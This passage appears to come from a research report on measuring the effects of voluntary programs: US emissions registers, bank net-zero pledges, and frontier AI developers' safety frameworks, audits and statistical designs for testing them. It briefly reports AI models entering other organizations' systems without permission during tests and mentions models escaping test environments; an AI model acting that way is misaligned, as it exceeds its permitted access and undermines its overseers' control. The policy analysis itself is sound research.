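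Energy spending is an imperfect measure of emissions. A plant that switched from coal to gas could cut its emissions without lowering its energy bill. Some chemical companies in Climate Wise promised to cut nitrous oxide, a powerful greenhouse gas that escapes when they make an ingredient of nylon, and those cuts would not appear in an energy bill. The programs could therefore have reduced greenhouse gases more than they reduced spending. But manufacturers pay for energy, so they had already found many of the easy ways to save it. This was less true of toxic waste, which had no price.

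Morgenstern and colleagues also tried the kind of joint model that researchers had used for Responsible Care's accidents. Their instruments were a plant's distance from the nearest EPA regional office and local membership in a national environmental organization. Distance predicted joining in only one year, and membership did not predict it in any year. The estimated effect of Climate Wise on electricity spending ranged from −76 percent for plants that joined in 1999 to +82 percent for those that joined in 1994. Morgenstern and colleagues rejected these results as implausible and relied on the matching instead.

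### Utilities that chose what to report

Reductions reported to the 1605(b) register grew from 63 million metric tons in 1994 to 277 million in 2004, with electric power companies reporting more than any other sector. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, checked utilities' reports against their actual emissions. Participants reported reductions while their overall emissions rose, and non-participants' emissions fell. Joining had no significant effect on carbon intensity, the amount of carbon emitted per unit of electricity.

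The check was possible because utilities also had to file detailed fuel data with a federal regulator, and carbon dioxide emissions are easy to calculate from fuel use. According to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), an early version of the study covered 550 reports, and in 323 of them the company's emissions had actually increased. Lyon blamed lax and inconsistent rules and did not accuse the companies of lying.

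The rules let a participant report on the whole company or on selected projects. Its baseline could be any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or its own estimate of what it would have emitted otherwise. It could also report emissions per unit of output instead of total emissions. Suppose a utility's emissions rise from 100 tons to 105 while its output grows by 20 percent. One plant cuts emissions by 10 tons, the others emit 15 tons more, and the company says it had expected to emit 120 tons in total. The utility could report a 10-ton cut at the one plant, a 15-ton cut against its own estimate, or a 12.5 percent drop in emissions per unit of output.

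| What the utility reports | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole company's total emissions | 5 tons more |
| Only the plant that improved | 10 tons less |
| The whole company against its own forecast | 15 tons less |
| The whole company's emissions per unit of output | 12.5 percent less |

Although every row is accurate, a researcher who used the reported figures to measure the program's effect would be measuring partly the company's choice of row, as well as what it did. Companies that stayed out filed no reports, so the researcher would have nothing to compare the figures with. Participants could also skip years, and a company has more reason to report after a good year. The mandatory toxics register has faults too, but a plant can't omit a listed chemical just because the figure is unflattering.

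These results don't show that joining the register raised emissions. The early version describes participants as large companies facing growing demand, whose emissions would probably have risen anyway. The evidence on why they joined is mixed. In 2007 Kim and Lyon reported that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. But by 2011 they had found that pressure from such groups made joining less likely, perhaps because the groups saw the register as greenwash, a way for companies to look cleaner than they are.

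By the 2004 reporting year, 417 organizations had used the register, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). The department tightened the rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures. In May 2025 it moved to rescind the reporting and verification rules (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

Mandatory reporting may itself lower emissions, as well as give researchers better data. Since 2010, US plants that emit more than 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year have had to report their emissions to EPA, which publishes them. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* uses difference-in-differences to estimate that the requirement lowered the emission rates of the power plants it covered by 7 percent. The effect was stronger at plants with publicly traded owners, as one would expect if investors read the figures.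 But large plants may have had other reasons to change in those years, including cheap natural gas, and some owners appear to have responded strategically.

### Banks and their borrowers

A bank's climate pledge mostly concerns other companies' emissions. In a net-zero pledge, a bank promises that by 2050 the activities it finances will add no greenhouse gases to the atmosphere overall. To get there, it can divest, by lending less to polluters, or engage, by continuing to lend while pressing borrowers to cut their emissions. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) tests for both using official European records of individual banks' loans to individual firms.

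Self-selection was strong here too. In an earlier version of their paper, which covered 19 countries, Sastry and colleagues found that the largest banks and those that already lent most to high-polluting industries were the most likely to pledge. Comparing the total lending of banks that pledged with that of banks that didn't would therefore be misleading, because a bank that specializes in steel will lend less when steelmakers need fewer loans, whether or not it has pledged.

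Detailed lending records help because many firms borrow from several banks at once. In simplified form, the comparison is

change in a bank's lending to a firm = change common to all the firm's banks + γ × whether the bank has pledged

The first term absorbs anything that happens to the borrower, such as a fall in its sales or a new carbon tax, so the program effect, γ, is estimated only from differences between banks that lend to the same firm. The invented figures below, in millions of euros, show a steelmaker that starts with a loan of 100 from each of two banks.

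| | Bank that pledged | Bank that did not | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| The steelmaker needs less credit | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| The pledging bank pulls back | 80 | 100 | −20 |
| The pledging bank pulls back and the other replaces the loan | 80 | 120 | −40 |

In the last row, the steelmaker has as much credit as before, so its pollution need not change. The pledge accomplishes nothing in this case, yet the method gives its largest estimate. The method is therefore better at showing that banks did not withdraw than at showing that a withdrawal mattered.

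In the earlier version of their paper, Sastry and colleagues found that banks with climate pledges reduced credit to the sectors they had marked as priorities. But banks without pledges behaved similarly, and the two groups' loan pricing did not diverge either. A bank that had pledged could have published its reduction in credit as proof that it was keeping its promise. In the April 2024 version, Sastry and colleagues conclude that net-zero banks neither cut the supply of credit to the sectors they targeted nor increased their financing of renewable energy projects.

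They also found no sign of engagement. Firms that borrowed from net-zero banks were no more likely than others to set targets for cutting their emissions, and their verified emissions did not fall more. This evidence is somewhat weaker because a firm has one emissions total however many banks it uses, so the researchers had to compare different borrowers, which may have differed in other ways.

Most studies of voluntary programs that find no effect are too imprecise to rule out a useful one, but Sastry and colleagues had enough data to rule out "even moderate-sized effects". Rachedi (2025) treats the result as close to greenwashing in *Business as Usual*, a set of slides discussing the paper at a Bank of Spain conference. Pledging did raise the banks' ratings for environmental and social conduct, which some investors use.

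The pledges could still have mattered in two ways. They may have changed what customers or regulators expected of every bank, including those that hadn't signed. Engagement may also take longer to work than the period the study covered, because a steelmaker can't replace a blast furnace in two or three years.

### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

Many of the banks had made their pledges through the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which began in 2021 with United Nations backing. The six largest US banks left in December 2024 and January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, and banks in other countries followed. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reports that the alliance relaxed its stance on alignment with the Paris climate agreement, arguing that a "wider range" of paths to net zero was compatible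 with the agreement. The alliance shut down that October after another vote.

The alliance lasted about four and a half years. Its members' promises ran to 2050 and most of their first interim targets were set for 2030, so it closed before anyone could check whether they had met them. Banks can keep their targets without the alliance, and some said they would. But they no longer have to meet a shared standard, and each can revise its target alone, as AI developers can revise their safety frameworks.

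The timing suggests that the pledges depended on political conditions. Many banks signed when governments and investors favored climate commitments. The largest American members left after Republican officials had threatened them with antitrust action and the loss of state business for belonging. A regulatory threat was also behind Climate Challenge, but it pushed firms to join rather than leave. Programs that firms join to please those in power may not survive when political power changes hands.

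If Sastry and colleagues are right that the pledges had not changed lending, the collapse probably had little direct effect on it. Their method could test this by comparing loans to the same polluting firms from banks that left and banks that stayed. If the pledges had restrained banks in a way the original comparison missed, the banks that left should have begun lending more to these firms than the banks that stayed. Banks did not leave at random, but comparing loans to the same borrowers would again control for changes in demand for credit.

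### Targets at other companies

Thousands of companies outside banking have set science-based targets, which commit them to cutting emissions at a pace consistent with the Paris agreement's temperature goals. In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) studied these targets using difference-in-differences and data on more than 700 firms worldwide. According to psychological research on goals, a specific and difficult target should improve performance, but Sun, Jia and Oliva describe the evidence on companies' environmental goals as mixed.

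Difference-in-differences can't remove the effect of plans that a company made before it set its target. Suppose a company decides in 2020 to close a coal-fired plant in 2023, and announces a science-based target in 2021 because it knows it will meet the target. Its emissions will then fall relative to those of similar companies, even though the target changed nothing. Choosing companies with similar emissions trends before the announcement would not be enough, because the plant was still running during that period. A researcher could look for such plans in earlier investment budgets or regulatory filings.

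Utilities have again set emissions targets. The Energy and Policy Institute's *Electric utilities falling behind on emission reduction targets* examined 23 of the most carbon-polluting US utilities. It used figures up to 2023 that the utilities reported on a template from the Edison Electric Institute, the association behind Climate Challenge. Almost all of them would have to cut emissions faster to reach their net-zero goals, and 11 had slowed their cuts since 2017.

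Those figures measure progress toward a goal, not the effect of setting one. A utility that promises a 50 percent cut and achieves 30 percent has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have cut only 20 percent, the promise may still have increased the cut by 10 percentage points.

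## Which research designs could work for AI safety frameworks

An AI safety framework contains dozens of promises, unlike a utility's climate target, which is a single number. Researchers who want to measure a framework's effect must first decide which of the developer's actions is the "treatment", their term for the thing whose effect they measure.

A study could measure the effect of publishing a framework. The counterfactual is then the same developer without a public document, though it might still have tested its models in private. The treatment could instead be a binding threshold, a promise to hold a model back if it reaches a stated capability before the safeguards are ready. The counterfactual is then the same developer with a framework that describes its tests but leaves open whether it would hold the model back. The treatment could also be outside review, with the counterfactual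 being a developer that has the same framework but checks its own compliance. These effects may differ a lot. A developer that already tested carefully might change nothing when it publishes a framework but change a good deal under outside review.

### Who has adopted what

According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collects every public version of these frameworks, twelve developers had published one by September 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and first proposed such frameworks, compares the contents of all twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table combines Zhu's dates with METR's comparison.

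| Developer | First published | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | No | No |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Yes | Yes |
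| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Yes | No |
| xAI (draft) | 10 February 2025 | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | No | No |
| Nvidia | 17 February 2025 | No | Yes |

The last two columns describe the versions in force in December 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that frameworks differ in how they define their thresholds, how often developers test, and whether the strongest response is to pause development or to delete the model. An estimate of the average effect of "having a threshold" would therefore combine frameworks that commit developers to different things.

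Outside review was rare until recently. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that only Anthropic and G42 had committed to it in May 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House to accept independent audits, though the agreement has no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

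The outcome should be something that outsiders can measure in the same way at every developer, with or without a framework. A developer's own test results don't meet this requirement because they depend on how thoroughly it tests. If its models had ten dangerous capabilities, and light testing found two before it adopted a framework while thorough testing found eight afterwards, the developer would seem to have become more dangerous. An outside team could send the same dangerous requests to every developer's released models and count the refusals, or record how many hours experts need to get around the safeguards. Neither measure covers how well a developer protects its models from theft, and both are only indirect evidence about catastrophes.

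### Invitation waves

The closest counterpart to the 33/50 invitations is a set of pledges the White House collected. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. Signing in the first wave predicts publishing a framework, since six of those seven companies eventually published one, compared with two of the eight in the second wave.

A company's wave is a valid instrument only if it affects safety solely by making a framework more likely. That is almost certainly false, because the first wave contained most of the leading developers, just as EPA's first wave contained the largest polluters. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The first wave averaged 69.0 percent and the second 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues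 suspect that the early signers' practices already fitted the pledges better. The scores support this, because Amazon, Meta and Microsoft averaged about 69 percent before any of them had published a framework, so frameworks cannot explain their lead over the second wave.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 also allow a comparison between signatories that published a framework and those that did not. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more later, and eight of the 20 have not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as having published nothing. The other two are IBM, which has summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which has a framework for AI on its devices.

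All 20 companies promised to set thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Comparing the twelve that published a framework with the eight that did not would therefore measure what publishing adds to that promise. The comparison would also have to assume that the two groups are alike in every other way that matters, which is hard to believe because a company that neglects its framework may also neglect testing.

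The signatories had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and seven did so within 15 days that month. The shared deadline leaves researchers little variation in timing to study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger consider this problem typical of concentrated industries.

### Earlier membership as an instrument

In the Responsible Care studies, firms that belonged to the trade association before the program began were more likely to participate. The nearest AI equivalent to that association is the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, two months before the first framework, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have published frameworks, compared with six of the other 14 Seoul signatories.

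But the forum can affect safety directly. Unlike the chemical association, it was founded to promote safety. It publishes technical reports on how to put frameworks into practice, and a member could become safer by learning from them without publishing a framework itself. Membership of an older technology trade association would have less to do with safety, but it would also be a poor instrument. The largest companies belong to many such associations, so membership would mostly indicate company size.

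### Comparisons inside one developer

Studies of chemical companies could compare plants with the same owner, and studies of AI developers could compare models in the same way. A framework usually requires stronger safeguards only for models that cross a threshold, so a researcher could compare a model that crosses it with one from the same developer that falls just short. Both models have the same managers and face the same laws and competitors, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies.

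The assumption most likely to fail is that the developer uses the safeguards only on the model for which its framework requires them. Engineers can copy a filter for dangerous requests to another model far more easily than they can move treatment equipment to another plant. If the developer builds a filter because of its framework and uses it on both models, comparing the models will miss the filter's benefit, just as comparing one company's plants could miss the effect of its 33/50 pledge.

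The developer also decides which side of the threshold a model falls on, and some thresholds leave plenty of room for judgment. Google DeepMind once defined a threshold for AI that speeds up research as a substantial acceleration from 2020 to 2024 rates, and gave a doubling as the example. According to Zhu, the 2025 revision refers instead to "historical rates" and drops the example. A developer that wants to release a model soon may judge a borderline result to be just below the threshold. Models on either side would then differ in how urgently the developer wanted to sell them, as well as in their safeguards.

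Researchers could also compare the same model in public and internal use, since some commitments apply only to public release. This holds the model's capabilities constant. But a company has other reasons to be stricter with the public, including lawsuits, bad press and users it knows nothing about. Comparing a consumer app with a version sold to businesses has the same weakness. To attribute the difference to the framework, researchers would have to show that the difference grew when the framework took effect.

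### Revisions as a change of rules

When Responsible Care began to require outside audits, researchers could study a new rule within an existing program. AI frameworks change much more often. Zhu found 19 revisions at seven developers, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) records that Meta revised its framework again in October 2026. Of the significant changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced, three quarters weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

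Researchers could use revisions that loosen a commitment to test whether it had constrained the developer. If it had, the developer's behavior should change after the revision, relative to developers that kept their commitments. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment is one candidate for this test. A finding of no change would be ambiguous, though, because the commitment may not have applied to any model yet.

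Such a study assumes that the date of a revision is unrelated to what the developer already planned to do, and this assumption would probably fail. The chemical association set one audit rule for all its members, but an AI developer writes its own rules and may revise them because its next model is close to a threshold. That model might have received different safeguards from earlier models even without the revision.

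It is also hard to tell when a particular rule changed. Zhu compared each old text with the new one and with the developer's own account of the revision. Eight of the revisions Zhu traced came with an ordinary written account. Those accounts left 64 percent of the significant changes at least partly unidentified and gave no usable hint of 30 percent. Developers also replaced nine files without giving them a new version label. A researcher who relied on announcements would therefore date many changes wrongly, which would tend to hide any effect.

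Zhu's figures are somewhat uncertain because no second person independently coded the changes. Language models did the repeat coding, and their codes often differed from Zhu's on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only partly. The codes matched much more closely on whether the developer had announced the change at all.

Frequent revisions also leave little time to observe each version. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Four of them appeared between April and July 2026, and a company can take longer than that to develop a single model.

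### Too few similar firms to match

Matching needs a large pool of non-participants. For the twelve AI developers with frameworks, the obvious pool is the eight Seoul signatories without one. Mistral might be a tolerable match for Cohere, since both are smaller companies that build language models. But none of the eight builds models close in capability to those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

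The synthetic control method, which compares a participant with a weighted average of non-participants, does not solve this problem. If the non-participants spend $1 billion, $2 billion and $4 billion a year on computing, an ordinary weighted average cannot exceed $4 billion, so it cannot resemble a developer that spends $30 billion. The researcher would have to assume that the relationship between spending and safety stays the same at spending levels far above those of the non-participants.

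Later pledges leave even fewer developers to use as a comparison group. Microsoft, which was not among the six companies in the September 2026 agreement, signed ten principles for AI development that a British foundation published that December (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Four of the six also signed them. A new study would struggle to find a leading Western developer that had made no pledge, or to separate the effects of one pledge from those of another.

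### The arithmetic of twelve developers

Even a perfect comparison would involve very few companies, and for small groups researchers often use a permutation test. They first assume that frameworks had no effect, so each developer would have had the same result whether or not it adopted one. They then list every way of choosing which developers to call adopters, and for each one recalculate the gap in results between adopters and non-adopters. The one-sided p-value is the share of these assignments that give a gap at least as large as the observed gap.

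From July 2024 until February 2025, five of the twelve developers had a framework and seven did not. The number of ways to choose five from twelve is

12! ÷ (5! × 7!) = 792

so the smallest possible p-value is 1/792, or about 0.001. To reach it, all five adopters would have to do better than all seven others. A result can still fall below the usual cutoff of 0.05 with a little overlap. If the test uses only the developers' ranks, there are 35 ways to pair an adopter with a non-adopter, and the adopter must come out ahead in at least 29 of them.

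But the twelve are not really comparable. Suppose a researcher keeps only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, because they resemble one another most. In that period, three of the four had a framework and Meta did not. There are only four ways to choose which one lacks a framework, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.25, and even a very large difference between Meta and the others would not be statistically significant.

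Testing more models does not help much. If each of the twelve developers has ten models, the data set has 120 rows but only twelve decisions about frameworks. Models from the same company also share staff and methods, so treating them as 120 independent cases would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

Zhu's study shows how few cases there are even for a question about documents. Zhu tested whether developers hid more changes when they described a revision in prose than when they listed its changes. The test compared eight revisions, three of them described in prose, which gave 56 possible assignments and a p-value of 0.13. Zhu also checked whether developers became more open after California's law took effect in January 2026. The share of changes that they did not fully identify rose from 60 percent in three earlier revisions to 67 percent in five later ones. By the same method, a rise at least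 this large occurs in 11 of the 56 possible assignments, a p-value of 0.20. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from the rise.

A very small p-value would not show that membership caused higher scores. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than all ten other companies that Wang and colleagues examined. There are 8,008 ways to choose six companies from 16, and only one selects the six highest scorers, so the p-value is about 0.0001. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gap, but the members are also among the largest and most advanced developers, and they might have scored just as well if the forum had never existed.

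### Accidents are too rare to count

The harms that frameworks are meant to prevent may be rarer still. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 304 accidents in 23,780 plant-years, or 1.28 per 100. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for serious AI accidents, but the chemical rate illustrates the difficulty. Ten developers observed for three years provide 30 developer-years, so the expected number of accidents is

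30 × 304 ÷ 23,780 ≈ 0.4

At that rate, there is a 68 percent chance of no accident in three years, even if frameworks do nothing. Three years without an accident would therefore be little evidence about whether frameworks work. They would also be compatible with a true rate of up to almost 10 percent a year, more than seven times the rate at chemical plants.

If AI developers started at the chemical plants' rate and frameworks cut it in half, a study would need about 3,600 developer-years with frameworks and as many without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Twelve developers would take about 600 years to accumulate that total.

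Researchers could count less serious events, such as a model that escapes a test environment without doing damage. If each developer had several a year, researchers might be able to detect a large change in the number. But developers decide how hard to look for such events and which to disclose, and adopting a framework may change both.

### No baseline, and too much else going on

AI has no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory. No mandatory register recorded how safe developers' models were before September 2023, and any register a government creates now will start after all twelve developers have published their frameworks.

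Researchers could recover a small part of the missing record. Some developers, including Meta and Mistral, have released models that anyone can download and keep, so an outside team could run the same tests on old and new versions to see how each company's models changed. This would not work for models that a company has withdrawn and never released for download, and it would not show how the company protected its systems.

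Developers may also have acted before they published their frameworks. Suppose a company's models refused 60 percent of dangerous requests in May 2024, when it signed the Seoul commitments. It then hired a safety team, and its models refused 75 percent in January 2025, just before it published its framework, and 80 percent a year later. The improvement is 5 percentage points if measured from publication, but 20 if measured from signing. Measuring from signing includes the effect of this preparation, but it also includes general progress in the technology between May 2024 and January 2025.

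Spillovers to companies without frameworks are also likely, and would make the frameworks' effect look smaller than it is when the two groups are compared. METR offers example frameworks that any company can adapt, including one for developers that trail the leading companies, and engineers take their methods with them when they change employers.

Some frameworks make a developer's safeguards depend on its competitors. The second version of OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. The third version of Google DeepMind's lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. The effect of OpenAI's framework may therefore be much smaller once a competitor releases such a system. The usual methods for estimating a framework's effect assume that one company's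 result does not depend on what the others do, and these provisions contradict that assumption.

California's governor signed the state's AI law on 29 September 2025, only about seven months after the last of the twelve developers published its framework, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers appeared the same year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Any improvement since then could come from the law, the voluntary frameworks or both.

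### Studies that could be done

The most useful studies would ask narrower questions than whether frameworks make AI safer.

Before a developer releases its next model, researchers could publish exactly what they will check, such as whether the developer releases the model's test results on biological weapons by launch day. This would stop them from choosing a sample or measure after seeing which gives the more interesting answer. The choice of sample or measure reversed the results for 33/50. Researchers would have to interpret the promises themselves, because *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that many are too vague for anyone to determine whether the developer kept them. Such a study could establish what a developer did, but not that it would have done otherwise without a framework.

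Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for instance six months after a pledge, so that readers can tell whether the companies changed what they were doing. A statement of the company's plans made before the pledge would be better evidence, because the company could not adjust it afterwards.

A close study of a single decision could also show whether a framework mattered. Suppose a company's March calendar schedules a model's launch for 1 June. On 20 May a test shows that the model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds, and the launch slips to July while engineers add safeguards. If internal messages cite the framework and mention no other problem, the framework probably caused the delay. The evidence for this is much weaker if the company was also short of computing power in June.

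Researchers need access to internal records for this, and the records that become public are rarely a representative sample. Companies like to describe decisions that reflect well on them, while leaks tend to concern failures. Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers could examine whether anyone invoked the framework in that episode and what happened if they did. Such a study could show that a framework failed to change one decision, but not how often frameworks fail.

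When the data cannot support a single estimate, researchers can report bounds. Suppose developers with frameworks refuse 80 percent of dangerous requests on average. Without any assumptions, the rate at which they would have refused without frameworks could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the frameworks' effect on them lies between −20 and +80 percentage points. Adding assumptions narrows this range.

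| Assumption added | Effect on adopters, in points |
|---|---|
| None | −20 to +80 |
| Without frameworks, adopters would have refused at least as often as non-adopters | −20 to +30 |
| Frameworks never make a developer less safe | 0 to +30 |

Readers can use the bounds that rest only on assumptions they accept. The first assumption is plausible here because the leading developers probably had better safeguards anyway. The second, that joining does no harm, is more doubtful. Some estimates for Responsible Care suggested that members did worse, and a company might likewise treat a published document as a substitute for effort. Bounds can rule out an advertised benefit as too large, but they will rarely prove that a small benefit exists.

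The best opportunity for an experiment is the audits that six companies have now accepted in a nonbinding agreement with the government's AI task force. The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, one of four deadlines the two sides set that month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Further deadlines, for control standards and board reviews, fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). If all six companies also have their first audits at the same time, nobody will be able to compare audited companies with unaudited ones.

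Even with a deadline for hiring auditors, a lottery could decide when they start work. It could assign three of the six companies to an audit in the first half of 2027 and the other three to one in the second half. Between the two rounds, an outside team would test the safeguards at all six. Because the order would be random, it could not depend on a company's risk or enthusiasm. There are only 20 ways to choose three companies from six, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. With all twelve developers, six early and six late, there are 924 ways, and the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.001.

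The order of audits would have to stay random. Homewood and colleagues discuss holding reviews every year or after particular events. Audits triggered by worrying test results would reach the riskiest developers first and bring back the selection problem the lottery had solved. Homewood and colleagues also cite research finding that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. If companies late in the queue start preparing early, the comparison will understate the audits' effect.

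Auditors could get a more precise answer by randomizing within each company. The frameworks that Zhu traced for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI contain roughly 40 to 70 commitments each, about 240 in all. Auditors could check a random half of each company's commitments. Six months later, a second team that did not know which ones had been audited would check them all. If the companies kept 75 percent of the audited commitments and 60 percent of the others, the difference would be 15 percentage points with a standard error of about 6, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance. The true error would be somewhat larger, because related commitments tend to succeed or fail together.

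This experiment would measure whether audits make developers keep their promises, which Homewood and colleagues call compliance. It would not measure whether the promises are adequate to control the risk. It could also overstate the effect of audits if staff moved their effort from the unaudited commitments to the audited ones. Suppose a company would have kept 65 percent of each half without an audit, but with one it keeps 75 percent of the audited half and 55 percent of the unaudited half. The experiment would show a gain of 20 points, although the company kept no more of its promises overall. To detect this, the auditors could leave some companies out of the first round and compare the total share of promises kept by audited and unaudited companies.

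## What the findings suggest about AI safety frameworks

Until someone runs such an experiment, anyone judging a framework has to rely on the record of the older programs and a few studies of whether AI companies kept their earlier pledges. Those studies don't show whether the pledges changed what the companies did, because a company can keep a promise to do something it was going to do anyway.

### Checking the White House pledges

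The most detailed study covers the eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two researchers separately answered all 30 for each of 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Their answers matched 76 percent of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

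The average company scored 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. Companies got no credit for safeguards they kept private. Fourteen got full marks for labeling AI-made sound and images, but many of them did so because they had no models that produce either. The lowest average was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues report that average as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they give Palantir full marks in their table and none in their text.

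OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria, but the scores don't show how many it would have met without signing the pledge. The pledge added about 3 percentage points if OpenAI would have met 24 anyway, and 50 if it would have met only 10.

### Who was already ahead

Members of environmental programs often differed from non-members before they joined, and the same is probably true of AI developers that sign voluntary commitments. The first group of White House signers outscored the second by 24 points. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the first group's two-month head start explains little of the gap. The first group consisted of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum and a smaller company, Inflection, which scored 37 percent, below the second group's average. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that being a leading developer mattered more than signing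 early.

Ratings of frameworks have the same problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July. The table compares their grades for safety frameworks with their grades for current harms.

| Company | Published a framework | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | C |
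| Meta | Yes | C- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | No | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | F | F |

The five companies with frameworks got the five best grades for frameworks, which follows almost automatically from having one. But Z.ai and Alibaba, which don't have frameworks, did better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which do. This doesn't show that frameworks fail, because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, not everyday harms. But a government or customer who takes a published framework as a sign that a company is careful in general could easily be wrong.

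Counting incidents could mislead in the other direction, making frameworks look less effective than they are. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission during tests. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed test incidents. All three companies have frameworks, but they also build some of the most capable models, much as the companies that joined 33/50 had the most pollution to cut.

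### Safeguards that pay

Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, which cost its members money, but it did not detectably reduce pollution, which often cost them nothing. AI companies' disclosures show a similar pattern. All 16 companies in the White House study described what their models could do, which helps to sell the models, but only five reported safety evaluations.

This pattern should apply to protection against theft. A developer loses its main asset if a competitor steals its model weights, so it has a reason to guard against ordinary thieves whatever its framework requires. A framework could still help by making managers fix weaknesses they would otherwise put off. Stopping a hostile government costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the public. A voluntary promise to do that is likely to be weaker, as Anthropic's has become. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's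 RSP v3.0*, the company kept its existing security but turned a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

Anthropic's chief executive thinks competition can make safety an advantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had decided their choice. He writes that those companies then almost always took more interest in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is plausible because engineers choosing an employer can tell AI developers apart, whereas chemical companies shared a single reputation. The mechanism should work best for practices that recruits can see and care about.

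### What an auditor of AI would check

Responsible Care's auditors examined management systems, and researchers found no detectable effect on average emissions. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee all of this. The accord could avoid Responsible Care's mistake, because judging whether a control works is more demanding than confirming that it exists. But it could also repeat the mistake, because the auditor needs a standard to judge by, and the companies have agreed to develop the standards together.

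The choice of standard matters in testing for dangerous capabilities. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits to several lapses during its framework's first year. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. An auditor could catch the delay by checking dates, but catching the weak tests requires someone who can rerun them. Weak tests are the more serious fault because they can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six.

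Under Anthropic's current framework, a third party checks every year whether the company has followed its main procedures. This check resembles the chemical industry's audits. Williams and Freund note that the framework requires outside review of the company's risk assessments only under narrow conditions. Amodei reports that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. They would be closer to the nuclear industry's inspectors, but those inspectors could also report a serious problem to a regulator with the power to close the plant.

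### A regulator in the background

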